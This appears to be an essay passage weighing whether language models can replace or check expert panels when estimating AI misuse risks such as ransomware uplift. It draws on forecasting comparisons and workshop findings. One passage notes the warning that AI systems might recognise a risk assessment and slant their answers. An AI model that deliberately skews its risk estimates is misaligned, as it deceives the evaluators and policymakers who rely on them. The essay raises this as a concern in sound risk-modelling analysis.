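Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with professional forecasters on new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals finished above every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the site's open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

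Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and that the institute extrapolates from that single round. It also notes that GPT-4.5, an older language model, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the institute itself acknowledges that the old human baseline grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, and it also found the two sides about level.

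Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants on ForecastBench and found that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, none demonstrably beat the market price it had been given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. The superforecasters' median came close to beating it but also fell short, so the result doesn't show that people are better. It does show that an entrant can score well on such questions by copying the market price.

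People estimating misuse have no market price to start from. In the malware question, they can start from the baseline instead, and staying near it is safe. But staying near the baseline is probably wrong when estimating the number of criminal groups under a much more capable AI system, and this is the question on which the language models' estimates diverged.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists types of questions on which the good forecasting record may not hold. Misuse questions fall into several of these types.

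The misuse estimates are conditional, meaning they answer questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff expected this to improve gradually, but still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

Estimating uplift also means estimating a causal effect. An estimate that assumes an AI advance has happened can reflect fast AI progress in general as well as the help that the advance gives criminals. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed, to study whether AI can tell causes from mere conditions. A simulated company network would allow much the same experiment for cyberattacks and would be more relevant to uplift.

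Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters, human and artificial, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The institute's experts said that telling a language model to assume fast progress doesn't correct for this, because the model then raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what the assumption implies. This is worrying for capability conditions, which require that kind of reasoning. A panel that raises its estimate a little for each harder puzzle would look properly sensitive to the evidence, but it might only be responding to the suggestion that the AI is now more impressive.

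Language models' general forecasting record is a reason to take their estimates seriously, and a fairly strong one for questions such as how much cybercrime the FBI will record in 2027. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many people would take up crime if they had an AI system that nobody has yet used for it.

### Who should supply the estimates

Lorenz and Fritz come closest to proposing that language models replace the expert panel. They conclude that their results support this for estimating stated quantities from a fixed briefing, with closer scrutiny wherever panels diverge. Their main argument is that models are fast and can be run repeatedly. All the runs in their paper cost about $530, so risk modelers could update their estimates whenever the evidence changed.

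The case for using language-model estimates is fairly persuasive for the probability of a step with a known baseline. The models differed from the experts by less than the experts differed among themselves, and a modest error at one step has a limited effect on the total. The case is not persuasive at all for quantities. A risk model filled in by Opus 4.1 would contain 13 times as many attacks as one filled in by the experts, and the choice of language model would affect the result more than almost anything else in the risk model.

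If organisers stop convening experts because a language model is cheaper, there will also be no new expert answers to compare later models with. All the evidence on how language models compare with experts on misuse comes from studies in which experts answered too. Lorenz and Fritz say that studies with published individual answers are rare, and they had two to work with in cybersecurity.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes automated forecasting as "a promising supplement to human elicitation". Despite its objections, Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, but it keeps people involved in every client forecast. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. It says that they sometimes misapply probability, trust their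 own reasoning too much or miss connections, but adds that people do too.

The view that language models should "supplement" experts is hard to disagree with, partly because it leaves open what to do when their estimates differ. If experts estimate 30 criminal groups and a language model estimates 175, an average of about 100 matches neither estimate. It would make more sense to ask both what limits the number of criminals, and to run the risk model with each figure.

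A more cautious approach is to keep the experts' numbers and use language models only to check them. A language model can help with this even if its own estimates are wrong. If SaferAI had tested the ransom question on one before the study, it would probably have found the ambiguous phrase for a few dollars. A language model could also have immediately flagged that one expert's answer was a third of the baseline. SaferAI currently does mostly the reverse, using a language model to supply the numbers and a single expert to look for implausible ones.

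*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of the September 2026 workshop, gives some support to both sides. It lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from human experts as an obstacle to risk modelling, and the workshop's participants found the early work with language models promising. But it also warns that AI systems might recognise a risk assessment and slant their answers. This is mainly a reason not to let them supply the estimates. It is also a weaker reason not to use them as a check, because a language model that understates a risk would reassure experts who had made the same mistake.

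On present evidence, it is probably best to divide the work between language models and experts by factor. Several language models from different companies could estimate every factor first. Where the models agree and the factor is a probability near a known baseline, an expert could review the result quickly. Experts would then spend the rest of their limited time on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the arrangement, and the arrangement would miss any error that all the models share.

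None of these arrangements makes the figures suitable for making decisions. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers in their exercise, including the human estimates. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which qualitative descriptions don't allow.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further on the most extreme outcomes, arguing that probabilities of human extinction from AI don't come from any validated method and that putting a number on a guess makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Its authors limit this criticism to existential risk and view forecasting in general favorably; one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The argument is weaker for a step in a ransomware attack, which is much closer to experience than extinction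 is, but it applies fairly directly to AIRO's longer-range figures.

The essay also argues that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they can examine. Language models make this harder in one respect, because the reasons they write can omit the calculation that produced the number, as happened with the ransom. A minister who restricted an AI system because a dashboard showed a 6% chance of catastrophe would have to explain why 6% was the right figure when one of the four models behind it had estimated 1.5%.
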